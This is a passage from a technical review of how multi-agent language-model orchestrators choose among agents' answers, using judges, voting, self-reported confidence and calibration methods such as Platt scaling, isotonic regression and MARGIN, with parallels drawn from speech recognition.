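A judge that reads the answers side by side can pick a right answer that most agents missed. Ji and colleagues tested this on 16,278 questions, using a stored set of eight answers for each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers and, as the judge, ranked each set without knowing which answers were right. An answer picked at random was right 42.5% of the time, the majority answer 63.8%, and the judge's top choice 69.0%.

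Combining the two signals worked best, at about 71%. This rule gives each answer a weight that falls with its rank, and the orchestrator adds up the weights for each distinct answer. For example, if five answers have weights of 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, and the top two are A while the other three are B, a plain vote chooses B by three to two, but the weighted vote chooses A by 41 to 14. If the judge had instead ranked the two A answers first and last, B would have won by 29 to 26.

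The judge's advantage depended on how many answers there were and how many of them were right. With only two answers, its top choice beat the vote by 13.5 percentage points, and Ji and colleagues found that tied votes didn't explain the gap. With 14 or more answers, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. When more than about five eighths of the model's answers to a question were right, the judge alone scored 3.2 points lower than voting. Most orchestrators poll only a handful of agents, so the results for small sets matter more to them.

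The test applied judging and voting to the same stored answers, so it compares the two like for like. The prompts may still favor the judge. Each one asked the model to consider a different option, to make the answers more varied, and this could leave more right answers outnumbered than ordinary sampling would. The study didn't test self-reported confidence, so it doesn't directly show that a judge beats it. In the Argonne audit, the most confident agent did about as well as a majority vote, which suggests that a judge may be better than self-reported confidence, but the two studies used different models, questions and sets of answers.

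Part of a judge's skill seems to come from knowing the subject. On 713 sets in which the right answer was outnumbered, the judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68% of the time when it saw the answers with their reasoning, and 65% of the time when it saw only the answers. When Ji and colleagues swapped the reasoning between answers, the figure fell to 48%. The judge therefore checked whether the reasoning supported the answer, but it could often recognize a plausible answer without seeing any reasoning. On questions that the model seldom answered correctly, the judge's rankings were worse than chance.

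Judges also differ greatly. Landesberg gave five of them the same 500 prompts and measured how much of the possible improvement over random choice each achieved. The share was 69.4% for GPT-5.2, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. When it gave a pair different scores, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2, but it gave tied scores to 59.7% of pairs, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5.2.

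A judge can even do worse than a majority vote. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) reports that, on 198 difficult science questions, majority voting was right 16.7% of the time and a judge with 32 billion parameters was right 6.6% of the time. Both figures are far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so these sets of answers were unusual and the result may not apply to others.

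For open-ended questions, a judge can also combine answers. The biomedical system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) replaced majority voting with a judge that scores each answer for correctness, completeness and support from the retrieved documents. The judge then selects one answer or merges several, because different models may pick up different parts of the evidence. When the answer is a program, the orchestrator may not need a judge because it can run tests.

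#### Choosing before anyone answers

A controller can also choose by comparing descriptions of the agents. In *LLMs Can't Say 'I Don't Know'*, Dechrai describes BraidFlow, a chat platform with seven specialist agents. At first, each agent rated its own relevance from 0 to 100, and the platform chose the agent with the highest score above 60. Dechrai replaced the seven ratings with one call to a language model that reads a short description of every agent and chooses between them. The new controller used about 1,300 tokens per choice instead of 2,100, and cost about a quarter as much.

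The controller made the expected choice in all five test cases. In one, a request to translate a legal document into Mandarin, which none of the agents could do, it gave every agent 30 or less and chose none. In earlier runs it had given the technical writer 65, on the grounds that a writer could help structure the translation, and Dechrai had to rewrite the prompt. Five cases are too few to generalize from, and the account includes no matching scores for the old method, so it isn't evidence that comparing agents leads to better choices than asking them to score themselves.

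Confidence can also help to train a controller that never asks for it in use. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, trained one to choose both a role, such as critic or programmer, and a model for each step of a task. During training, the penalty for cost was

penalty = λ × confidence × cost of the chosen model

with confidence taken from the token probabilities of the model's output and normalised across models. When a model was already confident, cost counted for more, so the controller learned to use cheaper models for such steps. The system averaged 78.2% on five benchmarks, against 73.5% for the best rival. The rivals were other multi-agent systems, and the main comparison doesn't include one that simply picks the most confident agent.

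### When different models assess themselves

The best evidence for self-assessment in mixed pools comes from models that answer questions about images. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested 24 groups of these models on 20 datasets. Each model answered the question and scored its own answer without seeing the others, and the answer with the highest score became the group's answer. The study compared 34 ways of computing the score, without recalibrating any of them. These methods used token probabilities or the model's verdict on whether its answer was true, not a stated number such as 85.

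Each group was compared with its best single model, chosen separately for each dataset after the results were known. This is a demanding standard, because an orchestrator would not normally know in advance which model is best. Most groups could still beat it with some scoring method. One group of four different models scored 88.0% on a test of reading text in images, while its best member scored 87.0% alone. But with the same scoring method, the group scored about 4 percentage points below its best member on a safety test.

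Small changes in the method could reverse the result. The table gives accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures, for two ways of asking a model whether its answer is true. One, which Smith and Ferrie call P(True) Search, looks for the word "True" or "False" in the reply and uses that word's probability. They note that P(True) Confidence isn't designed for models that reason at length before replying.

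| Group | Best member alone | P(True) Confidence | P(True) Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8% | 81.8% | 76.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 81.7% | 71.4% | 83.8% |
| Three runs of Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 81.7% | 81.5% | 84.1% |

GLM alone scores 71.4%, the same as the second group scored with P(True) Confidence. The method apparently picked GLM almost every time there, although Qwen was the better model by 10 points. In the first group, the same method matched Qwen's own score and seems to have picked Qwen almost every time. Turning on Qwen's reasoning changed which model was picked most often but hardly changed Qwen's score. This is the offset problem in a working system, caused here by how the software read the replies.

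This problem doesn't arise in the third group, because runs of one model share a scale, and P(True) Search improved on every single run. Copies of Gemma did worse than random in the Argonne audit, but the two results are compatible because the methods differed. Smith and Ferrie used the probability of a true-or-false verdict, while the Gemma agents stated a number and did not answer independently, since they were reading a shared discussion.

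Some of the reported success depends on choosing the scoring method after seeing the results. The best of 34 methods for a given group and dataset will look better on those results than it would on new questions, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Smith and Ferrie present these figures as what a developer could achieve with full knowledge of the conditions of use. They recommend starting with several answers from one strong model, and using a mixed group only when those conditions are narrow and well understood.

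Smith and Ferrie also compared self-assessment with methods that need training. On one set of everyday questions about images, a simple token score beat the best single model by 2.6%, and a trained method called V3Fusion beat its own best member by 2.2%. On another set, about the text on book covers, V3Fusion gained about 2% and the token score lost 3%. These comparisons are rough because Smith and Ferrie had to approximate the original group of models, and the book-cover results use different measures of success.

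### What self-reports can add

Self-assessment has practical advantages over these alternatives. It needs no training set, which many image datasets lack, and no second model to act as judge. Each agent can score its answer without waiting for the others. It also works for open-ended answers, which are harder to vote on, as *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) points out.

An agent may also have information about its own abilities that no judge has. In BraidFlow, each agent had private instructions on when to speak. The Python specialist's, for example, told it to bid high for data pipelines and low for work on web pages. A new agent brought its own instructions, so nobody had to change the selection rule. The central controller has only a summary. Dechrai warns that it could miss a condition such as taking on problems with iPhone apps only when the user has supplied an error report.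 The Alexa skill that recognises an animal but has no recording of it is similar, because its public description wouldn't reveal the missing file. DiSRouter, which trains agents to assess their own abilities, also produced results that favoured self-assessment over an outside router.

Most of the tests described here are unlikely to reveal this advantage of self-reports. On an olympiad problem or a biology question, every agent and the judge can read the same text, so an agent's only private information is how it arrived at its answer. A better test would give the agents different documents, tools or permissions, then compare selection by self-report with selection by a judge on the same responses. The shared-board system of Salemi and colleagues comes closest because its helpers hold different files, but they only volunteer or decline to help.

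An orchestrator can also ask each agent for facts that only the agent can know, such as whether it has the file or permission it needs, and have a judge compare the agents' answers. Amazon already asks Alexa skills for some facts of this kind.

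## Putting scores on a common scale with a fitted mapping

When Smith and Ferrie compared raw scores from different models, a small change in how the software read the replies could send almost every question to the weaker model. An orchestrator can try to prevent this by passing each agent's scores through a separate function before comparing them. Some of these functions use only the agent's earlier scores. Others also use a record of which answers were right, and only these can take the agents' abilities into account.

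### Scaling without outcomes

Min-max scaling stretches an agent's past range of scores so that it runs from 0 to 1:

scaled score = (c − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

When the lowest and highest scores set the scale, one unusual score can distort all the others. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how language-model agents behave in games, instead normalises its own evaluation scores with the 5th and 95th percentiles and clips the results to the range 0 to 1.

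A z-score measures how far a score lies from the agent's average, in units of the agent's usual spread:

z = (c − mean) / standard deviation

Rank matching replaces an agent's score with its percentile, the share of that agent's earlier scores that are no higher. Quantile matching converts agent A's score into agent B's score at the same percentile.

These methods need only a log of earlier scores on similar tasks, which takes almost no effort to collect. They keep each agent's own answers in the same order, except that methods that cut off extreme values can create ties. But they can change which agent is chosen, and the new choice isn't always better.

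Suppose agent A reports 0.93 and agent B reports 0.80. Agent A's scores average 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and agent B's average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The percentiles below assume that both agents' scores are roughly normally distributed.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 0.93 | 0.80 | A |
| Z-score | −1.5 | +1.0 | B |
| Percentile | 7th | 84th | B |
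| Past success at this score | 80% | 70% | A |

The z-scores show that A is less confident than usual and B is more confident than usual, but A's answers at below-average confidence are still better than B's at above-average confidence. A map fitted on past outcomes turns A's 0.93 into 0.80 and B's 0.80 into 0.70, so it chooses A. The raw scores also choose A, but by luck, because both they and the z-scores would be the same even if A were right only 50% of the time at 0.93.

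Normalising scores without outcome data erases real differences in ability because it gives every agent the same average score. If agents' scores vary independently, rank matching chooses each agent equally often, however good it is. For example, if one agent is right 90% of the time, another is right 50% of the time, and neither agent's scores predict when it is right, rank matching gives 70% accuracy, while always using the better agent would give 90%.

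The method works better when agents are about equally good and differ mainly in how they use the scale. The earlier agents X and Y were each right on 70% of tasks. X's scores of 0.95 and 0.85 become z-scores of +1 and −1. Y always reports 0.80, so its standard deviation is zero and its z-score is undefined. The usual fix, which *M3-BENCH* also uses, is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, giving Y a z-score of 0. The orchestrator then makes the same choices as with full maps and is right 80% of the time.

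Normalising every agent's score in the same way can't change which agent is chosen. *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Source LLMs* (2025), for example, describes a debate system that multiplies all its agents' confidences by the same factor so that they average 5.

The choice of formula may matter little when all the formulas use the same information. *UMAS* (2026) compares six ways of turning credibility scores into weights between 0 and 1. These weights determine how much one agent's output counts when the system updates its estimate for another. With Llama 4 Scout, the average AUROC for the resulting uncertainty estimates ranged only from 74.0% to 74.6%.

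### Maps fitted on outcomes

A recalibration map estimates an agent's chance of success from its score. In the table, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) turns a probability into log-odds, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Method | Estimated chance of success | Values to fit | Effect on the order of one agent's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(c) / T) | 1 | Keeps it |
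| Platt scaling | σ(ax + b), where x is c or logit(c) | 2 | Keeps it if a is positive, reverses it if a is negative |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln c − b ln(1 − c) + d) | 3 | Keeps it if a and b are positive |
| Histogram binning | Past success rate in the score's bin | 1 per bin | Creates ties within bins and can reverse the order of bins |
| Isotonic regression | Best-fitting steps that never go down | Depends on the data | Never reverses it, but creates ties |

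To fit the first three, one chooses the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. That means minimising

−Σ [ y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q) ]

where q is the estimated chance and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Temperature scaling needs the least data because it has only one value to fit. Setting T = 2 reduces the odds for a score of 0.9 from 9 to √9 = 3, so the score becomes 0.75. A score of 0.5 doesn't change, and no temperature can bring a higher score below 0.5. This form of temperature scaling therefore can't correct the scores of an agent like GPT-5.2-Codex, whose average estimate was well above 50% although most of its patches failed. Platt scaling can, because b shifts all the scores up or down.

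Platt scaling also works on scores that aren't probabilities. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies it to the difference between the scores a model gives to the words "True" and "False" when asked about its own answer, and fits a and b on 500 question-and-answer pairs. Beta calibration becomes Platt scaling on the log-odds when a equals b, and temperature scaling when d is also zero. Log-odds are infinite at scores of exactly 0 or 1, so the orchestrator has to move such scores slightly inwards before using formulas that rely on them. This matters for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose most common report is 100.

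Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve but needs data in every bin. With 1,000 past tasks spread evenly over ten bins, a measured success rate of 75% in one bin has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. In isotonic regression, the data determine how wide the steps are. Suppose an agent has reported 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 twenty times each, and was right 50%, 70% and 60% of the time. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges them and maps both 0.8 and 0.9 to 65%.

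Jeon and colleagues wanted to avoid both bin boundaries and the assumption that success always rises with the score. Their map uses Bayes' rule:

P(right | c) = r × p(c | right) / [ r × p(c | right) + (1 − r) × p(c | wrong) ]

Here r is the overall share of right answers, and the other two terms describe how often the recogniser gives a score near c when it is right and when it is wrong. They estimated these terms as smooth curves. This takes many examples of both right and wrong answers, and they had more than 80,000 training recordings.

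A mapping can also use other inputs alongside the score. *Active and Semi-Supervised Learning in ASR* (2019), a study of speech recognition, matches confidence to word accuracy either with a curve fitted to the token score alone or with a linear regression that also uses features such as how often the recogniser gets the word right and how many alternatives it considered.

One model can instead score every agent's answer. *RACER* (2026) does this because models differ in how well they calibrate their own evaluations. For each dataset, it uses the best-performing single model to score all the candidates. This avoids a different scale for each agent, but the scores are no longer self-reports, and the scoring model lacks any private information the agents have.

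### How many outcomes a map needs

Suppose one agent is right 75% of the time and another 70%, and each attempts a separate set of n tasks. A standard formula gives the n needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30] / (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

Comparing the agents' overall success rates takes 1,250 tasks for each agent. To compare A's success rate at a score of 0.93 with B's at 0.80, the formula gives about 290 tasks at each score, since the gap between the success rates is 10 points. If A reports a score near 0.93 on one task in ten, collecting 290 such cases takes about 2,900 tasks.

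Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, which then depends on how often exactly one agent is right. If only the better agent is right on 10% of tasks and only the other is right on 5%, about 470 shared tasks are enough. A 3S-style orchestrator already polls every agent on each request, so it could collect this paired data if somebody checks all the answers and not just the one it used.

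An orchestrator can act on a difference between agents without first proving it. With 100 separate tasks each, the 75% agent would come out ahead about 79% of the time. Choosing whichever agent leads would then lower accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with always choosing the better one. Small samples are a problem mainly when the orchestrator fits separate mappings for many combinations of agent, score and task, because it then makes many noisy comparisons and favours estimates that happen to be too high.

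Very accurate agents need more data because their failures are rare. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, the best system had 96.6% accuracy and an average confidence of 97.7%. With only 11 errors, the accuracy has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the 1.1-point gap is weak evidence of slight overconfidence. *PolyRoute* also warns that ECE is especially noisy with so few errors.

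### Speech recognition

Updating speech recognition software can change the scale of its confidence scores. Kumar, Liu and Gong (2014), in *Normalization of ASR confidence classifier scores via confidence mapping*, describe products that accept a recognised phrase only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Some developers had shipped devices with the threshold built in, so an update that shifted the scores could make a working product reject correct phrases. In their tests, updates reduced correct acceptances by an average of 21% at the old thresholds. When the new scores were mapped onto the old scale, correct acceptances rose by 1% to 2% instead.

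This kind of mapping preserves how a threshold behaves but doesn't turn the score into a probability. Afshan, Kumar and Wu (2021), in *Sequence-level Confidence Classifier for ASR Utterance Accuracy and Application to Acoustic Models*, write that such normalisation "imparts no meaning to the scores". They instead trained a classifier to predict the share of words in an utterance that the recogniser got right, so that a score of 0.9 would mean 90% accuracy.

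Choosing between recognisers is closer to routing. In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, calibration made selection beat the best single recogniser in every combination. But it didn't always beat selection by raw score:

| Recognisers combined | Word errors, best one alone | Selected by raw score | Selected by calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 6.84% | 7.24% | 6.80% |
| 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 4.76% | 5.33% | 4.61% |
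| 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 | 4.76% | 4.39% | 4.63% |

In the last row, raw selection made fewer errors. Jeon and colleagues note that raw scores sometimes gave very accurate results but were less consistent. An orchestrator's designer who can't test every combination therefore has good reason to calibrate.

Gitman, Lavrukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-based Ensembles of End-to-End Speech Recognition Models*, fitted a single map to all the models' scores together. For two models, it chooses one of them whenever

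a × c₁ + b × c₂ > t

and the other otherwise, with a, b and t fitted by logistic regression on 100 recordings from each dataset. In one test, they combined a general English model with a version adapted to African American speech from several regions. The general model got 31.2% of words wrong on that speech, the adapted model 8.3%, and the combination 8.7%. On audiobooks, where the general model was better, the figures were 3.7%, 5.3% and 3.8%. The combination came close to the better model on both kinds of speech.

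A hundred recordings were probably enough because the right choice was usually clear. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks from one that succeeds on 50% takes only about 17 tasks per agent, according to the sample-size formula.

The quality of the score made a large difference even with the same kind of map. On recordings of British and Irish accents, Gitman and colleagues got 75.3% correct selections from one type of model when they used the product of token probabilities as the score. A default measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible outputs gave 81.9%, and the best of 2,960 measures, chosen separately for each dataset, gave 93.6%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the measure was chosen and tested on the same validation recordings. Even so, the comparison suggests that improving a poor score can help more than fitting a better curve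 to it.

Microsoft reached a similar result when choosing between a recogniser on a user's device and one on a server. In *Confidence-Features and Confidence-Scores for ASR applications in Arbitration and DNN Speaker Adaptation*, Kumar, Al Bawab and colleagues (2015) started with a selector that used both recognisers' confidence scores, then added the 20 measurements behind each score, such as noise levels and the number of likely alternatives. The selector's AUROC for telling which recogniser had done better rose from 0.927 to 0.950. Training the selector took more than 35,000 recordings, but sending the extra measurements added only about 0.2% to the data for a typical five-second recording. An agent's contract could likewise require it to report a few facts behind its score along with the score itself.

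### ReConcile's fixed steps

*ReConcile*, the 2023 round-table system, had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss a question and state their confidence between 0 and 1. Because the models gave high scores to almost everything, its designers spread the scores out before using them as voting weights:

| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
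| Above 0.6 and under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

They considered Platt scaling but rejected it because it needed too many labelled examples for a system designed to work with only a few.

The steps can reverse a vote. In the earlier example, one answer of "12" at 0.95 lost a raw weighted vote to two answers of "15" at 0.6 and 0.5, but with ReConcile's weights, "12" wins by 0.8 to 0.2. However, like any map shared by all the agents, the steps can't change which agent has the highest score, except by creating ties.

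On questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning, choosing the most confident agent gave 74.7% accuracy, a majority vote gave 77.1%, and the rescaled weighted vote gave 79.0%. Most of the rescaled weighted vote's advantage seems to come from the weighting, not the rescaling. In a separate comparison, rescaling raised accuracy from 78% to 79% on 100 of these questions and from 84% to 85% on 100 school mathematics questions, a gain of about one question on each test. The designers also tried four other sets of weights on the same two tests, and some did slightly worse than no rescaling.

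### When better calibration doesn't improve selection

Alazraki, Castrejon and colleagues (2023) tested calibration in *How (not) to ensemble LVLMs for VQA*, using questions about detailed facts related to a picture, such as where a particular bird lives. They gave each of three models, PaLI, PaLM and GPT-3, Wikipedia text that Google Lens had found from the picture. Each model's score was the length-adjusted probability p of its answer. They fitted a separate temperature t for each model and replaced p with p^(1/t).

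| | PaLI | PaLM | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.6% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ECE before and after | 0.121, 0.039 | 0.175, 0.131 | 0.272, 0.127 |
| Brier score before and after | 0.182, 0.164 | 0.272, 0.256 | 0.278, 0.221 |

Choosing the highest probability gave 49.2% accuracy both before and after calibration, slightly below PaLM alone. A perfect selector would have reached 57.5%. A logistic regression on all three scores reached 50.6%, and adding z-scores or a small neural network made little difference.

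PaLM and GPT-3 still had an ECE of about 0.13, so the test doesn't show what perfect calibration would achieve. But the more flexible methods failed, which suggests that the scores contained little information about which model was right. The speech recognisers' scores separated right words from wrong ones much better, which may explain why calibration helped there.

Knowing whether Lens found something was more useful than the probabilities. In a larger test with nine models, the best single model was right 48.8% of the time. Using the Lens-based model when Lens found something, and a model given a caption of the picture when it didn't, raised accuracy to 52.4%. A far more elaborate system, in which a larger model checked each step of the reasoning, reached only 53.4%.

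### Calibrating before combining

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) calibrated agents' scores before combining them. They formed 30 pairs from 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The agents in each pair answered a question, read each other's reasoning and answered again. Beta calibration, fitted on separate questions, converted each score into an estimated chance that the answer was right.

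Their main method, confidence-gated fusion, first decides which of an agent's two answers to keep. It accepts the answer given after the debate only if the log-odds of the agent's confidence have risen by more than a fitted threshold. It then combines the two agents' remaining confidences, c₁ and c₂. If the answers match, the combined confidence is

σ(logit(c₁) + logit(c₂))

If they differ, the more confident agent wins, with confidence

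σ(|logit(c₁) − logit(c₂)|)

If two agents report confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, their combined confidence is 0.90 when they agree and 0.63 when they disagree. These formulas assume that the agents provide independent evidence, which is unlikely after a debate. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a fitted discount, whose median was 0.65. At that value, the two results fall to 0.81 and 0.59. With verbalized confidence, the discount reduced ECE from 0.112 to 0.063. It didn't change any of the chosen answers, because the method applies it only after picking a winner.

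The table shows results with verbalized confidence, relative to the better single agent without debate. F1 measures how accurate the answers are, counting both missed and false labels. AUARC is the average accuracy as the system discards more and more of its least confident answers, so it is higher when the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Change in percentage points | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Stance (VAST) | Stance (EZStance) | Hate speech (HatEval) | College subjects (MMLU) |
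|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, better agent after debate | −4.82 | −6.02 | −8.20 | −3.25 | +4.37 |
| F1, more confident agent after debate | −5.31 | −6.16 | −7.25 | −2.77 | +4.41 |
| F1, debate only after disagreement | −0.16 | −2.21 | −0.64 | +4.81 | +3.14 |
| F1, gated fusion | +0.50 | −0.57 | −0.92 | +3.40 | +3.44 |
| AUARC, gated fusion | +7.59 | +7.79 | +2.71 | +1.41 | +3.98 |

The second row shows the result of choosing the agent with the higher calibrated score on each question. For these pairs, this method lost an average of 3.4 points over the five tasks, only slightly less than the 3.6 lost by always using the agent that had done better on validation questions.

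Gated fusion avoided most of the loss in F1 that debate caused, but on three of the five tasks it changed F1 by less than one point. It improved AUARC more clearly, with gains for 26 of the 30 pairs. The combined score was therefore a better guide to which final answers to trust, even where the answers were no better. All the debate methods used calibrated inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from calibration.

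### Ties, flat maps and changing tasks

Coarse scores limit what any map can do. Fitted maps would correctly rank GPT-5.2's usual 95 above Gemini 3.1 Pro's usual 100, but they would do so every time those two scores occurred together, including on questions where only Gemini was right. Under rank matching, Gemini's 100 covers everything from about the 32nd percentile to the top, so its rank depends on an arbitrary rule for ties. Dai and Wang also warn that when scores cluster on a few values, most ECE bins are nearly empty, which makes the measured calibration error unreliable.

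If a score doesn't discriminate, its fitted map is flat, as with Gemma's mathematics answers in the Argonne audit. Scores that discriminate in the wrong direction, like Llama's in the household simulation, are sometimes recoverable. Isotonic regression flattens them, but Platt scaling with a negative a would reverse their order and keep the signal. This would be risky unless the reversal also appeared in new data, since it could easily be specific to one environment.

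A map that is accurate on the tasks used to fit it can also become inaccurate when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose an agent that reports 0.9 is right 95% of the time on routine requests and 55% on unusual ones. If past requests at that score were half routine and half unusual, the map turns 0.9 into 0.75, and the orchestrator chooses this agent over one with a steady 70% success rate. If unusual requests later make up 80% of those at that score, the first agent is right only 63% of the time, but the orchestrator still chooses it because the map still turns 0.9 into 0.75.

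Afshan and colleagues found that the confidence of their older word-by-word classifier matched its accuracy less closely when the task changed. The correlation between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band of scores was 0.95 on general speech like its training data and 0.78 on voice searches. For their newer classifier, the correlation fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. These correlations may understate the problem, because a classifier whose scores were all 20 points too high could still have a correlation of 1.

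Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, found a similar problem across languages. Models trained on English examples were overconfident in other languages, apparently more so in languages further from English. They changed the training to limit overconfidence and then fitted a temperature for each model in a cascade. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy over 15 languages rose from 76.2% to 77.3% with the same amount of computation. Accuracy rose most in Swahili, from 63.3% to 67.0%. With a tighter limit on computation, however, the method's accuracy in Urdu was about one point lower than an ordinary cascade's.

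If an agent's overall success rate has changed but the distributions of its scores on right answers and on wrong answers have not, the orchestrator only needs to update r in the formula of Jeon and colleagues. For example, a score that corresponded to a 75% chance of success when r was 70% corresponds to about 56% when r falls to 50%. A change in the mix of tasks usually alters those distributions too, so the orchestrator needs either new outcomes to refit the whole mapping or a method such as Armstrong's, which keeps adjusting its corrections during use.

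## Correcting scores as outcomes arrive

A recalibration map can become inaccurate when a provider updates the model without changing its name, a developer rewords the prompt, or the tasks change. The agent's scores may not show that any of these changes has happened.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested how well models adjust their confidence to a task's difficulty. They asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. Each model also stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared this with the real chance from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% but the real chance was 9.6%. On easier versions, the models tended to be underconfident.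 A correction map fitted on easy tasks would raise such models' scores, even on harder tasks where the scores should be lowered.

Difficulty also raised overconfidence much more in some models than in others. Each 10-point fall in the best achievable chance of success added about 10 points of overconfidence for Claude Haiku 3, but about half a point for DeepSeek-R1. The two models guessed about equally well, but an orchestrator that had fitted their maps on easy versions would have favoured Claude Haiku 3 on harder ones.

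A map fitted on earlier tasks can still improve calibration on new ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a learned map on one set of factual questions and applied it to others. ECE fell by 13.9 points on average, which was less than with a map fitted on the same set, and transfer was weaker when either set was about obscure subjects. Armstrong got a worse result with programming tasks in the first version of *MARGIN* (May 2026). Corrections learned on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy problems, lowered ECE on the harder BigCodeBench only from 0.665 to 0.576, while corrections learned on BigCodeBench itself lowered it to 0.144.

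### How MARGIN works

MARGIN updates its corrections after every outcome. It needs only each agent's answers, stated confidence and results, so it works with agents whose internals are hidden.

For each agent, it divides the confidence scale into three equal bands: below one third, from one third to two thirds, and above. In each band it keeps a running average of the agent's accuracy and another of its stated confidence. When an outcome arrives, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the band that held the score changes as follows:

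accuracy ← 0.96 × accuracy + 0.04 × outcome

confidence ← 0.96 × confidence + 0.04 × stated confidence

The correction factor is an agent's average accuracy divided by its average stated confidence. If an agent is right 60% of the time when it states 0.90, its factor settles at about 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. A later report of 0.90 becomes 0.60, and one of 0.75 becomes 0.50.

Both averages start at the middle of the band, so the factor starts at 1 and doesn't change the first scores. In this example, the expected averages give a factor of about 0.78 after 25 outcomes and 0.67 after 100.

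A band with few outcomes gives an unreliable factor, so MARGIN blends it with the agent's overall factor, a step called shrinkage. With n outcomes in the band,

blended factor = [n / (n + 100)] × band factor + [100 / (n + 100)] × overall factor

Suppose the same agent has 300 outcomes in the top band and 25 in the middle one, where it states 0.50 on average and is also right 60% of the time. The middle band's own factor is 1.2 and the overall factor is 0.69, so the blended factor is 0.79. This lowers the agent's 0.50 to 0.40, although 0.60 would be accurate. Blending protects against chance results in a band with few outcomes, but here the bands really do differ, so it moves the score in the wrong direction.

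The orchestrator multiplies each agent's stated confidence by that agent's correction factor, caps the result at 1, and weights the agent's vote by the corrected score. Two programs rarely match exactly, so on programming tasks the program with the highest corrected score probably often wins.

The weight of 0.04 sets how quickly MARGIN discounts old outcomes. After a sudden change in an agent's accuracy, 36% of the resulting error in its accuracy estimate remains after 25 outcomes and 13% after 50. Adapting this quickly also makes the estimate noisier. Even after thousands of outcomes, it is only as precise as a plain average of 49. If two agents with true success rates of 75% and 70% report the same confidence, MARGIN will rank them correctly only about 71% of the time.

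Some reputation systems punish failures faster than they reward successes. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, a weight of 0.02 after successes and 0.06 after failures would give an estimate of

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2) = 0.57

Armstrong therefore uses the same weight for both, on the assumption that the agents don't adjust their reports in response to the corrections.

### Calibration after a change of tasks

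The October 2026 version of *MARGIN* makes narrower claims than the May version and compares the method with simpler ones that also learn during use. One adjusts a Platt curve slightly after each outcome. Another tracks the success rate in each of ten confidence bins, giving older outcomes less weight. A third ignores stated confidence and uses the model's success rate over its last 200 outcomes. The table shows ECE for nine models after three changes of task, with every method keeping what it had learned before the change.

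| Method | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | School to competition mathematics | HumanEval to the same problems with stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.668 | 0.262 | 0.086 |
| MARGIN | 0.130 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Moving Platt curve | 0.153 | 0.046 | 0.019 |
| Fading success rate per bin | 0.281 | 0.051 | 0.028 |
| Recent accuracy alone | 0.435 | 0.083 | 0.042 |

MARGIN was clearly best after the move to BigCodeBench. In mathematics, its lead was clear only over raw confidence and, narrowly, the Platt curve. With stricter tests, none of its differences from the other learning methods was conclusive. Armstrong pools predictions from 100 random task orders before measuring the gaps, so opposite errors in different orders can cancel out. An orchestrator sees its tasks in only one order, so its ECE could be higher.

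Much of MARGIN's lead over recent accuracy in the first column seems to come from memory length. The BigCodeBench set had 148 problems in the May version, so a 200-outcome window would still contain HumanEval successes at the end of the set. When Armstrong lowered MARGIN's weight to 0.005, giving it a memory of about 200 outcomes, its ECE rose to 0.471.

Without any earlier history, four of the five simpler methods that Armstrong tested had a lower ECE than MARGIN on BigCodeBench, by 3 to 8 points. The comparison with the fifth, the fading success rate, was inconclusive. Recent accuracy alone beat MARGIN by 7.4 points. The simpler methods probably did better because MARGIN starts from the agent's stated confidence and adjusts it gradually. If an agent states 0.9 but is right 20% of the time, MARGIN still converts 0.9 to about 0.65 after ten outcomes, while a plain average is already near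 0.2.

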